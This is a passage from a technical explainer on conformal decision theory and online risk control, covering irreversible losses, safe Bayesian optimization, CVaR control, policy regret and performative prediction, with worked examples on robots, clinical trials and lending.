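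The equivalence applies to algorithms, and converting an algorithm changes the decisions it produces. A particular sequence of decisions can still reach gradient equilibrium and have high regret. Lee and colleagues use the conversion to transfer guarantees in both directions. They derive gradient-equilibrium algorithms whose error bounds hold over every stretch of a run, not just on average over the whole run, and regret-minimizing algorithms that need no step-size tuning.

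### Why the best utility in hindsight may be out of reach

Ideally, a controller would earn as much as the best fixed strategy in hindsight that meets the same loss limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that no method can always do this. Their counterexample is a game with two actions and two kinds of conditions, here called calm and rough. The player chooses without knowing the conditions and must keep the average penalty at or below zero.

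| Action | Reward if calm | Penalty if calm | Reward if rough | Penalty if rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If at most half the steps are rough, a player who is always bold meets the limit and earns 1 per step. If every step is rough, the player can be bold only half the time, and the average reward is 0.

The opponent starts with rough conditions and keeps them until the player has been bold on at most 3/4 of the steps so far. If that never happens, the player breaks the penalty limit. When the share does fall that low, the opponent provides an equal number of calm steps and then starts again. At the end of each calm period, exactly half of all steps have been rough, so in hindsight the player could have been bold throughout and earned 1 per step. But the player was cautious on at least a quarter of the steps up to the end of the last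 rough period. Those steps make up at least half the run, so the player was cautious on at least 1/8 of all steps, and the average reward is at most 7/8. The same shortfall recurs after every cycle.

Mannor and colleagues also identify the highest reward a player can guarantee when there is a single limit. In this game, it is 1 − q, where q is the share of rough steps. If half the steps are rough, the player can guarantee 0.5, while the hindsight reward is 1. A conformal controller could meet the penalty limit here because the cautious action is a perfect fallback, but no method could also guarantee the hindsight reward.

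Later work avoids this result by restricting the data or the comparison. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) lets the losses vary arbitrarily but assumes the constraints are independent draws from one distribution. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the learner with a more limited rival that must stay within its budget over every window of K steps, rather than only over the whole run.

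*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) measures regret only against actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. In the game above, only the cautious action does, and it earns −0.5 per step when half the steps are rough. A method could therefore have no regret by this measure and still earn far less than the 0.5 that Mannor and colleagues show is possible.

All these comparisons also assume that a different choice would have met the same data. Policy regret, a stricter measure, drops that assumption.

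## What does an average-loss bound mean when one loss cannot be undone?

When a harm is permanent, a long-run risk bound only limits how many times it may happen. With a target of 0.1%, the bound permits ten full losses in 10,000 decisions, plus a constant. That constant is 11 for the settings of the earlier worked example (λ_1 = 1, λ_safe = 0, η = 0.1 and K = 1), so the total is 21. This may be a good guarantee when a full loss is a dented parcel, but nobody would accept it for deaths.

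### The target as a budget

The controller also tends to use up this allowance. Every step without a loss raises λ by ηε, which is 0.0001 here, so 10,000 such steps raise it by 1. The increase is the same whether the setting was safe or the controller was lucky. If disasters begin at λ = 0.6, a controller that starts at the fallback value of 0 reaches that value after 6,000 steps without a loss. Cutting the target to 0.01% delays this to 60,000 steps. A cap on λ below 0.6 would prevent it, but whoever sets the cap must already know where disasters begin.

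One might hope that a low enough target would rule out even the first disaster. It does so only while the controller is using its fallback. By the summation identity, the total loss before step t is ε(t − 1) + (λ_1 − λ_t)/η. A full loss at step t adds 1, and the new total is still below the theorem's limit by

ε + (λ_t − λ_safe)/η + K − 1.

This is positive whenever λ_t is above λ_safe. So at every step where the controller acts less conservatively than its fallback, the bound allows a full loss, however small ε is.

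### When the first loss ends the run

A conformal controller becomes more cautious after a loss, which helps only if there are later decisions. If a rescue drone flies 499 steps without a loss and is destroyed at step 500, its average loss is 0.2%. The bound at step 500 is 0.1% + 11/500, or 2.3%, so the run satisfies the guarantee, even though lowering λ can no longer help.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product. Each factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one step, given that none has happened before, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. A constant risk of 0.1% per decision gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions, the risk per decision has to be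 about one in a million.

Learning may not prevent a catastrophe, even if it brings the average risk down to zero. Suppose an agent's chance of catastrophe is 1/t at each step t from the second onward. Its average risk over 10,000 steps is below 0.1%, but its chance of surviving all of them is (1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × ... × (9,999/10,000), which is 1 in 10,000. Algorithms with no regret in the usual sense can behave like this, because only their average excess loss has to approach zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total excess risk over the run, compared with that of a human mentor, to go to zero.

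### When no safe decision is left

In other cases the run continues, but in a state that no decision can repair. A delivery robot that has fallen down a staircase and blocks the emergency exit causes a loss at every step, whatever λ is. As with the robot whose brakes fail for good, eventual safety does not hold and the average loss tends to 1. Stopping does not work as a fallback here, because the robot still blocks the exit. The fallback has to work from every state that the bolder decisions can lead to.

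The choice of loss can hide the damage. If the loss counts only collisions, the robot wrecked at step 500 incurs one full loss and then none over the 9,500 steps it spends motionless. Its average loss is 0.01%, a tenth of the target, and anyone who monitored only that number would think the run had gone well.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, find a similar flaw in some measures of regret. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before trying one. Some earlier work compares the agent with the best policy on the states the agent visits. By that measure, an agent in Hell counts as a success because all actions there are equally bad.

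No algorithm can guarantee a high reward in this problem without further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual assumptions into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid fatal errors, or the agent can get outside help. Conformal decision theory draws on the first two. The known fallback is prior knowledge, and requiring it to work from any state makes every error recoverable in terms of the loss.

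### When one scale has to hold every loss

The theorem needs losses between 0 and 1, which is awkward if they range from scuffed walls to serious injuries. If a scuff costs $100 and an injury costs $1,000,000, dividing by the larger figure gives a scuff a loss of 0.0001. With a target of 0.001, the robot can scuff a wall at every step and λ will still rise, because the average cost of $100 is below the permitted $1,000.

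A target of 0.000001 would limit scuffs to one in 100 decisions, but λ would need about a million clean steps to recover from one injury. The designer could instead cap every loss at $100, but then an injury would lower λ no more than a scuff does, and a target of 1% would permit one injury in every 100 decisions.

Feldman and colleagues use separate control variables for several targets. Doing the same for scuffs and injuries would solve the problem of scale, but the variable for injuries would still fall only after an injury.

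### A target of zero

If no loss is acceptable, the obvious choice is ε = 0. The update becomes λ_{t+1} = λ_t − ηℓ_t, so λ never rises. The theorem then limits the total loss over a run of any length to (λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K, which is 11 in the example. Ten full losses bring λ from 1 down to the fallback value of 0, and with partial losses the total can come close to 11.

A fixed limit on the total loss is much stronger than a limit on the average, but it still allows the first catastrophe. A larger step size reduces how many more can follow. With η = 1, a single full loss takes λ from 1 to the fallback, where it stays because λ can't rise. The controller can rule out that first loss too only by starting at the fallback, which it would then use for every decision.

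The zero target creates two further problems. First, the fallback must now have an average loss of zero over K steps, and since losses can't be negative, its loss must be zero at every step, which leaves no time for braking. Second, small losses accumulate. A loss of 0.01 per step, perhaps from passing people slightly too closely, moves the controller from λ = 1 to its permanent fallback in 1,000 steps.

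### Counting near misses

A controller can react before any harm occurs if its loss measures something that usually precedes the harm. Lekeufack and colleagues, for example, used the distance to the nearest person as the loss for their robot. The controller still becomes bolder until losses appear, but these losses are close passes instead of collisions.

How much this helps depends on how often a near miss leads to harm. With the settings above, the bound permits 21 near misses in 10,000 decisions. If one near miss in 100 ends in a collision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision is about 19%. If one in ten does, the chance is about 89%. The theorem limits only the number of near misses, so the fraction that end in collisions has to be estimated from other evidence. That fraction can change with λ, because a faster robot has less time to keep a close pass from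 becoming a collision.

Some harms come without warning. A child may run out from behind a parked van, or a sensor may fail on a road where every earlier pass left a wide margin. In other cases the warning comes too late for the controller to adjust enough. With η = 0.1, a full near miss lowers λ by about 0.1, so if the collision follows three steps after the first warning, λ has fallen by only about 0.3. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that an agent may sometimes be able to detect "close calls", but they consider it unrealistic for the agent to observe the exact probability of catastrophe. In their model it receives no such signal.

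### A hard filter beneath the controller

Another remedy is a safety filter like those built on barrier functions, but with a test that doesn't change with λ, so that protection from disaster no longer depends on average loss.

However, the filter can lead the controller to propose bolder actions. A blocked action causes no loss, so λ keeps rising, and in time the controller may propose the boldest action at every step. Even a filter with a small error rate will then eventually let one through. Counting each intervention by the filter as a loss would lower λ, so the controller would propose fewer actions that need blocking.

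The filter also needs to know which actions are dangerous. SafeOpt, a method for finding good settings by trial and error, shows what this can involve. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model predicts the result of each untried setting and the next trial depends on those predictions. For every candidate x, the model gives an estimate μ(x) of a safety score and a standard deviation σ(x), and a negative true score means that x is unsafe. SafeOpt tries only candidates with

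μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0,

along with a few that the user knows to be safe. It sets β from a number B, which the user supplies as an upper limit on a measure of the complexity of the true safety function. If B is correct and the model suits the function, SafeOpt makes no unsafe trial at all when it can measure safety exactly, and none with high probability when the measurements are noisy.

### Safe Bayesian optimization with a permitted share of failures

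In practice B is hard to know. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop the assumption and adjust β with the conformal update. In the notation used here, with λ larger for bolder choices,

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε′ − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise. As λ falls from 0 to −1, β grows from zero to infinity. At λ = −1 and below, the method tries only the candidates already known to be safe, which are its fallback.

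The internal target ε′ is set lower than the user's target ε to offset the constant in the bound. For 50 trials with ε = 0.3, η = 2 and λ_1 = 0, ε′ is 0.276, and the method runs at most 15 unsafe trials, or 30%. The guarantee requires no assumption about the safety function.

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every target above zero, but the proof also needs ε′ to be at least zero. At these settings, εT, the permitted number of unsafe trials, must therefore be at least 1.5. With 50 trials and a target of 1%, εT is only 0.5, so the method would have to avoid every unsafe trial. It can't guarantee that, because its first choice outside the known safe set may be unsafe.

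SafeOpt is meant to avoid all unsafe trials, but in simulations with a badly chosen model, its share of unsafe trials stayed above 30% for a considerable part of a 50-trial run. The conformal method stayed within its 30% target throughout. When SafeOpt's assumptions were correct, it ran no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best possible result. The conformal method reached 84.5% with a 10% target, so allowing two unsafe trials in 20 improved the result only slightly in that case.

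When the safety measurements are noisy, the method counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured score exceeds a margin. For 25 trials and a 10% tolerated chance of breaking the target, the margin must be large enough that noise exceeds it with a probability of at most 0.42% per trial. Choosing this margin requires a known limit on how often large noise values occur, or noise samples to estimate that limit.

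Zhang and colleagues mention drug discovery as an application, where an unsafe trial means that patients suffer side effects. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) extend the method to trials in which a new treatment must not do much worse than the standard one would have done for the same patient. Nobody observes the outcome the standard treatment would have had, so they use batch conformal prediction to calculate an upper limit for it from past patients. Because this limit can be wrong, the controller's target has to be lower than the violation rate the user accepts. If the user accepts violations for 5% of patients and the limit fails for 1%, the controller aims for about 4%.

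Avery and colleagues give an example in which the user accepts violations for 1% of patients. In a trial with 1,000 patients, ten could do worse than the agreed tolerance allows, and the guarantee does not limit how much worse. Avery and colleagues write that controlling the violation rate alone is "not sufficient for most high-risk applications", including medical ones.

### Controlling the average of the worst losses

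Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share p of the losses, does take their size into account. It is difficult to control online because nobody knows during the run which losses will end up among the worst. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* handles this with an auxiliary threshold c_t, a running estimate of where the worst share begins. At each step it computes a substitute loss,

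s_t = c_t + max(ℓ_t − c_t, 0)/p,

and updates λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − s_t). With p = 0.15, c_t = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a loss of 0.5 gives s_t = 3.05 and lowers λ by 2.95η. A step without loss raises λ by 0.05η, so it takes 59 such steps to undo the drop.

For any fixed threshold, the average of s_t is at least the CVaR, and the best threshold makes them equal. A second algorithm adjusts the threshold c_t after each step to keep the average of s_t close to what the best fixed threshold would have given. Keeping that average near ε then keeps the CVaR near ε, with an excess that shrinks like 1/√T.

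The theorem assumes that losses stay within a known range and take their lowest possible value as soon as λ falls below its own range. This requires a perfect fallback that takes effect immediately. The toxicity experiment has such a fallback, since a language model that returns no answer causes no harm. The portfolio experiment does not fully meet this requirement, because its most cautious position is an index of ten-year Treasury bonds, which can also fall in value.

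In the first experiment, λ was a cutoff on the toxicity score that a biased classifier gave to answers from a small Llama model. A second classifier replaced human judges and supplied the true loss. With p = 15% and a target of 0.1, the CVaR settled near the target, even when the answers became more toxic over time. In the second experiment, λ was the share of a portfolio invested in the S&P 500 between 1991 and 2025. The target was an average loss of about 1% on the worst 15% of days. The CVaR over moving 180-day windows stayed close to the target on average but rose modestly during the 2008 crisis and other periods of market stress.

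A limit on CVaR still allows individual disasters, because CVaR is an average over the worst fraction p of losses. If every loss is either 0 or 1, CVaR is the share of full losses divided by p, as long as that share is at most p. A limit of 0.1 on the worst 15% is therefore the same as a limit of 1.5% on the ordinary average, which allows 150 disasters in 10,000 decisions. When losses vary in size, CVaR differs from the ordinary average because it penalizes a few large losses more than many small ones with the same total.

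A smaller p would allow fewer disasters but weaken the theorem's guarantee. With p = 15%, λ_1 = 1 and the step size of 0.05 from the experiments, the theorem's constants give a limit of about 0.27 after 10,000 steps, while the target is 0.1. With p = 5%, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. To permit less than one full loss in 10,000 decisions at the same target, p would have to be below 0.1%.

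### Asking for help before acting

A mentor can supply information about a danger before anyone has encountered it. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the agent may ask at any step what the mentor would do, and it can apply the advice to similar situations. The advice becomes less reliable as the situations become less alike.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, their algorithm's total excess risk and the share of steps at which it asks for help both go to zero as the run gets longer.

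Their later paper extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. The agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor goes to zero, but this can be extremely slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/22), so halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

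Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor may be just as careless. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. A doctor supervising a surgical robot may be able to answer in time, but a fast-moving car may reach an unfamiliar hazard before its mentor can respond.

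## Does the bound survive when decisions change later data?

The long-run risk bound survives, provided the controller still observes its losses and its fallback still works. Decisions often change later data. People who learn that a robot always brakes for them start to walk in front of it, and a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Such effects undermine batch calibration, because the cases collected under an old rule are not exchangeable with those a new rule produces. A conformal controller's bound still holds, but only for the run that took place. Under a different rule, people might have behaved differently and the losses might have been much lower.

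### Why the proof still works

The proof rests on the identity that the average loss after t steps equals ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1})/(ηt). This identity comes from summing the updates, each of which uses a loss that has already occurred, so it holds however the losses were produced. If the robot had started with a lower λ, the crowd would have reacted differently and the losses would have changed, but the identity would still have held, and the proof doesn't require comparing the two runs.

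The proof allows for an opponent who sees λ_t first, and a crowd reacting to a robot can do no more than such an opponent. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the matching result for adaptive conformal inference. When a system's own actions affect the outcomes, the recorded miss rate still obeys the bound that Gibbs and Candès proved, on every possible sequence.

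Feedback can still violate the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the controller observes the loss of each decision. Suppose a robot's sensors miss half of the total loss, and the controller records that half as zero. With a target of 0.1, the recorded average may settle at 0.1 while the true average is 0.2. The missed share can also grow with λ, since a fast robot may pass someone before its sensors measure how close it came.

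The bound holds if the learner observes its loss, even when the true outcome sometimes stays hidden. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* considers an adversary that reacts to the learner's past choices. The learner always sees whether its prediction set missed the true label, but it sees the label itself only if the set contains it. The ordinary update uses only whether each set missed. The paper's method also uses the revealed labels to evaluate thresholds the learner did not choose, which helps it approach the target coverage faster.

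Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a harder case, in which nobody ever checks a deployed prediction. At each step, the system either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label. It asks at random and weights each answer more heavily the more rarely it asks, which gives an unbiased estimate of how well each threshold would have done. Over a million steps, it asks about 1% of the time. Its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by a margin that shrinks like T^(−1/3), where T is the number of steps, even though every request for a label counts as a miss. But the proof assumes that the adversary fixed all the data in advance, so it doesn't cover an environment that reacts to the system's decisions.

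The fallback also has to work from every state that past decisions can lead to, including states that result from cautious decisions. The definition by Lekeufack and colleagues formally includes these states, but testing the fallback on recorded data covers only the sequences that earlier behaviour produced.

### When caution wears out the fallback

For example, a delivery robot's fallback is to stop. The loss is the share of the robot's required clearance that people occupy. The target is 0.1, with η = 0.1, λ_1 = λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. In trials before deployment, people walked around the stopped robot and the loss was zero.

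The robot is cautious for a long time after it is deployed, and people learn that it is harmless. They pass closer and closer, and some lean on it. Suppose that the average loss over the first 1,000 steps is exactly 0.1, so λ is back at 0. By then, people are so used to the robot that its loss is 0.2 per step even when it stands still. Each step now lowers λ by 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.01. The robot remains stopped as λ falls, so the loss stays at 0.2 and λ keeps falling.

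| Steps so far | λ | Average loss so far | Bound if the fallback still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.1010 |
| 2,000 | −10 | 0.150 | 0.1005 |
| 10,000 | −90 | 0.190 | 0.1001 |
| 100,000 | −990 | 0.199 | 0.1000 |

The average tends to 0.2, twice the target. The identity holds in every row, but the theorem's bound fails because the fallback no longer meets the theorem's condition.

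A steadily falling λ is the warning sign of a failed fallback. Here λ drops below −0.1, the lowest value it can reach with a working fallback, 11 steps after the failure. The average loss is still only 0.101 at that point, so anyone watching only the average would take much longer to notice.

This alarm works only while the robot is using its fallback. If λ stays well above zero, people's habits may have made stopping unsafe, and no one would notice until the robot needed to stop.

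The controller can't fix the problem, because it responds to losses only by becoming more cautious, and its caution caused the losses. Someone has to give the robot a different fallback, such as leaving the square. A longer test of the original fallback might have revealed the problem before deployment, but only if the people in the test had time to get used to the robot.

### When the bound holds but a better rule exists

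In the next example, the fallback works perfectly and the bound holds. The target and step size are again 0.1, and λ sets the robot's speed. The crowd behaves as follows:

- If λ has stayed at or below 0.5 for the last ten steps, people are calm and the robot loses 0.02 per step.
- If λ was above 0.5 at any of the last ten steps, people are upset and crowd the robot, which then loses 0.5 per step at any speed.
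- A stopped robot, with λ at or below 0, never loses anything.

A robot that keeps λ at 0.5 has a loss of 0.02 at every step. A conformal controller that starts at 0.5 raises λ to 0.508 on the first step, because 0.02 is below the target. This upsets people. Their reaction lasts 11 steps, because λ is above 0.5 for two steps in a row, and it brings λ down to 0.076. People then calm down, and λ rises by 0.008 per step until it passes 0.5 again.

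The cycle repeats every 66 steps. In each cycle, the robot loses 0.02 on 55 steps and 0.5 on 11, for a total of 6.6, so the average is exactly 0.1. The controller meets its target, yet its average loss is five times that of the fixed rule. It is also slower, since λ averages about 0.30 over a cycle instead of 0.50.

With a target of 0.05, the disturbances would be rarer but would still occur once every 176 steps. Capping λ at 0.5 would prevent them, if the designer knew that limit in advance.

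### Policy regret

The records from this run wouldn't show how much better the fixed rule is. A designer might take the crowd as the robot found it at each step and ask what λ = 0.5 would have lost there. The loss at each step depends only on the previous ten steps, so the answer is the same loss that the controller had:

| Comparison over one 66-step cycle | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Controller | 6.60 |
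| λ fixed at 0.5, facing the crowd that the controller produced | 6.60 |
| λ fixed at 0.5, facing the crowd that it would have produced itself | 1.32 |

Ordinary regret compares the first two totals, so compared with this fixed rule it is zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead, which compares each rule on the data it would have brought about. If f_t(x_1, …, x_t) is the loss at step t after the actions x_1 to x_t, the policy regret of a learner that took the actions X_1 to X_T is

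E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min Σ f_t(y_1, …, y_t),

where E is the expected value over the learner's random choices and the minimum is over the rival sequences y_1 to y_T, such as those that repeat one action. Ordinary regret uses f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y_t) for the rival, so the environment reacts to the learner's past while the rival secretly takes the current action. In the example, policy regret compared with the fixed rule is 5.28 per cycle, or 0.08 per step.

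Arora and colleagues show how an algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by making every action perform badly. Suppose that one action always makes the environment impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round. An algorithm that repeats this action has almost no regret, because every other action incurs the same loss from then on. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adversary that adapts.

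Low policy regret is much harder to achieve. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee it against every environment with unlimited memory. In their proof, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the learner's first action determines all later losses. The environment selects an action that the learner has some chance p of choosing first. If the learner chooses it, every action loses 1 from the second round on. Otherwise, every action loses nothing. The learner's expected average loss is therefore about p, while a rival that always takes another action loses nothing. With two actions, the environment can select the more likely one, so p is at least one half. The learner's ordinary regret is zero throughout, because all actions have the same loss after the first round.

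No fallback could work in that environment after a wrong first choice. When a fallback does work, the long-run bound also limits policy regret measured in losses. Losses can't be negative, so no other rule can beat the controller's average loss by more than ε plus the shrinking constant. The example's policy regret of 0.08 is within this limit.

If the environment's memory is limited to the last m steps, low policy regret becomes possible. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each chosen action for a block of τ steps, where τ is greater than m. The algorithm receives only the average loss of the block. Earlier blocks can affect the loss in at most the first m steps, so most of the block shows how the environment responds to the repeated action. If ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret over T steps is at most

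τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With R(J) = 3√J, a memory of ten steps and blocks of 350 steps, this comes to about 0.085 per step after a million steps. Longer blocks reduce the effect of earlier actions but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. At the best block length, the average policy regret shrinks like T^(−1/3).

In the crowd example, blocks of this length would show that λ = 0.5 keeps people calm. The conformal controller changes λ after every step, so it never tries one setting for long enough to find out. (The block method would also need a loss that includes delay, because otherwise the stopped robot would look best.)

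### Prediction sets among agents that react

A robot that plans around prediction sets faces the same circularity. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study agents that predict one another's movements and keep a safety margin around each prediction. The usual procedure is to calibrate the margin on recorded encounters and then use it. But a robot with a new margin drives differently, the other agents respond, and the prediction errors change. Their method repeats the calibration:

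1. Drive with the current margins, starting from zero, and record a set of encounters.
2. For each number of steps ahead, find the largest prediction error in each encounter.
3. Calculate new margins from these errors with the split conformal formula.
4. Move most of the way from the old margins to the new ones, and start again unless the change is small.

The procedure converges if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. For example, suppose driving with a margin of q metres leads to a newly calibrated margin of 3 − 0.5q. If the procedure starts at zero and adopts each new margin in full, it produces margins of 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 metres, and eventually settles at 2. If each extra metre changed the next margin by more than a metre, the procedure might never settle.

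Binny and Dixit express this condition by requiring the product of two numbers to be less than 1. The first number limits how much the margin can change when behaviour changes, and the second limits how much behaviour can change when the margin changes. They note that the second limit requires driving to vary smoothly with the margin. This may fail when a robot must choose whether to pass someone on the left or right, because a slightly larger margin can make it switch sides.

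Simulation tests of the method used the same total number of calibration encounters for one-time and repeated calibration. In the two-agent test, only one agent used margins, and the tolerated miss rate was 15%. In the three-agent test, all the agents used margins, and the tolerated miss rate was 10%. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

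| Method | Misses, two agents | Success, two agents | Misses, three agents | Success, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, with the prediction model retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

One-time calibration made the margins far too wide with two agents, so the robots sometimes blocked each other, and too narrow with three, where they missed four times as often as allowed. Repeated calibration brought the miss rates much closer to their limits. With three agents, however, the miss rate stayed slightly above 10% and the success rate did not improve without retraining the model each round.

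The stopping point was also not always stable. In the three-agent test without retraining, the margins met the stopping rule after four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued. The second round, with 9.8% misses and 89.5% success, had given better results than the fourth. This matters because the safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where the margins no longer change the behaviour that produced them. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies when coverage at such a point is possible in general.

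In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for safety in every round, including those before convergence. They start with a margin wide enough to be safe. After each round, they calibrate a new margin on the latest data and add an allowance for how people may react to the next change of plan. If recorded errors require a margin of 1.2 metres and the new plan can move a pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres, the next margin must be at least 1.7 metres. Large changes of plan need large allowances, so the method favours gradual changes.

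The allowance depends on a known limit on how strongly people respond to the vehicle, and that limit would be hard to establish for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. The method reduces each mission to one error score per type of robot and treats the missions as independent draws. If four of five tracking robots must stay within their margins, the mission's score for that type is the fourth-smallest error. The margins keep their coverage after each update, with high confidence over the calibration data, but the proof again requires a limit on how much a new margin can change the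 errors.

A conformal controller does not require convergence or a limit on people's reactions, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over a run.

### Outcomes of the actions not taken

Past actions can also determine which outcomes get recorded. Suppose a clinic uses prediction sets to compare two drugs. Half of its patients have mild symptoms and half have severe ones. Doctors give drug B to 80% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. The prediction sets for drug B miss the outcome for 5% of mild patients and 40% of severe ones. Among the patients who received B, the miss rate is 8.9%, which meets a 10% target. The miss rate would have been 22.5% if everyone had received B.

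Qiao and colleagues define an action's counterfactual coverage as the share of all cases, whether or not that action was chosen, in which its prediction set would have contained its outcome. They construct examples in which calibrating each action only on its own recorded errors leaves a gap between counterfactual coverage and the target, however long the run. In one example, adaptive conformal inference with a 90% target covered only about 42% of the outcomes that a rarely chosen action would have had.

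Their remedy weights each miss by the inverse of the probability with which the system chose the action. Let π_t(a) be that probability for action a. The weighted miss Z_t(a) is 1/π_t(a) if the system chose a and its set missed, and 0 otherwise. Each action has its own control variable, with the update

λ_{t+1}(a) = λ_t(a) + η(ε − Z_t(a)),

where ε is the tolerated miss rate. In the clinic, a miss on a severe patient who received B counts as 10 and a miss on a mild one as 1.25. Severe patients rarely receive B, and the larger weight makes up for this exactly. The weighted misses average 22.5% over all patients, so B's sets widen until the counterfactual rate meets the target.

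The identity still holds exactly, but for the weighted misses. Their average equals the counterfactual miss rate only up to random error, and only under two assumptions. First, the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors also judge patients by signs they don't write down, the weights are wrong. Second, every action must have at least some minimum probability π_min at every step.

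With known probabilities, the error in counterfactual coverage shrinks as 1/√(Tπ_min), up to a logarithmic factor. A run of 20,000 steps with π_min = 0.01 is therefore about as informative as 200 ordinary observations for the rarest action. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that improves on this rate must often return uninformative sets.

A second version also uses a model that predicts how likely each set is to miss, and corrects it with the weighted records. Its bias is the error in the predicted miss rate times the relative error in the probability. If these are 0.1 and 25%, the bias is 0.025, and it disappears if either error is zero. In the following tests, the gap is the distance from the target coverage for the action with the worst coverage:

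| Test | Adaptive conformal inference | Weighted misses | Weighted misses and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two actions with different average outcomes | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Simulated, 20 actions | 0.418 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Simulated, wrong probabilities supplied | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.030 |
| Shopping recommendations, men's data | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Stock rebalancing | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

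The improvement was large in simulations designed to contain strong selection effects. On the shopping and stock data, adaptive conformal inference already had small gaps, and weighting made little difference. An online version of an earlier weighting method did nearly as well in the simulations where it had the correct probabilities.

Using this method on a robot would be difficult because a conformal controller normally chooses its action deterministically. To satisfy the assumptions, the robot would occasionally have to take every action at random, including the riskiest. With π_min = 0.01, it would take each action about 100 times or more in 10,000 steps.

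The method also estimates the effect of only one action at a time, given the actual history. In the crowd example, the robot could estimate what would have happened if it had slowed down at a particular step, but not how people would have behaved after a thousand steps at moderate speed, which is the comparison that policy regret requires.

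## What can be guaranteed once a deployed rule has reshaped its own population?

The long-run risk bound covers only the losses that actually occur during the run. Guarantees about the population that a new rule will produce are harder to obtain, and the methods below need a limit on how strongly people react when the rule changes. Given this limit, a bank can relax its lending rule in small steps and keep its expected loss below the target after each one. It can also build prediction sets that will have the right coverage once its customers have stopped reacting, but the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the strength of the reaction. No method works in every case if people can react strongly enough.

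### A bank that changes its borrowers

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Consider a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at least θ. A loan can lower the borrower's chance of default by providing cash, or raise it by adding debt. When the bank moves θ, different people get loans, so the pattern of defaults changes. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of scores and defaults that results from each threshold. Perdomo and colleagues assume that this map is fixed, so a given threshold produces the same population whatever the bank did before.

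The sensitivity L limits how strongly the population reacts to a change in the rule. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's definition, if two rules are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs by at most L × d between their populations. In their lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of scores. Suppose a loan changes the chance of default by 0.2 and at most 3% of applicants have scores in any interval of width 0.01. The density is then at most 3, so L = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the decision for at most 15% of applicants, and the probability of any event by at most 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

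### Stable rules and optimal rules

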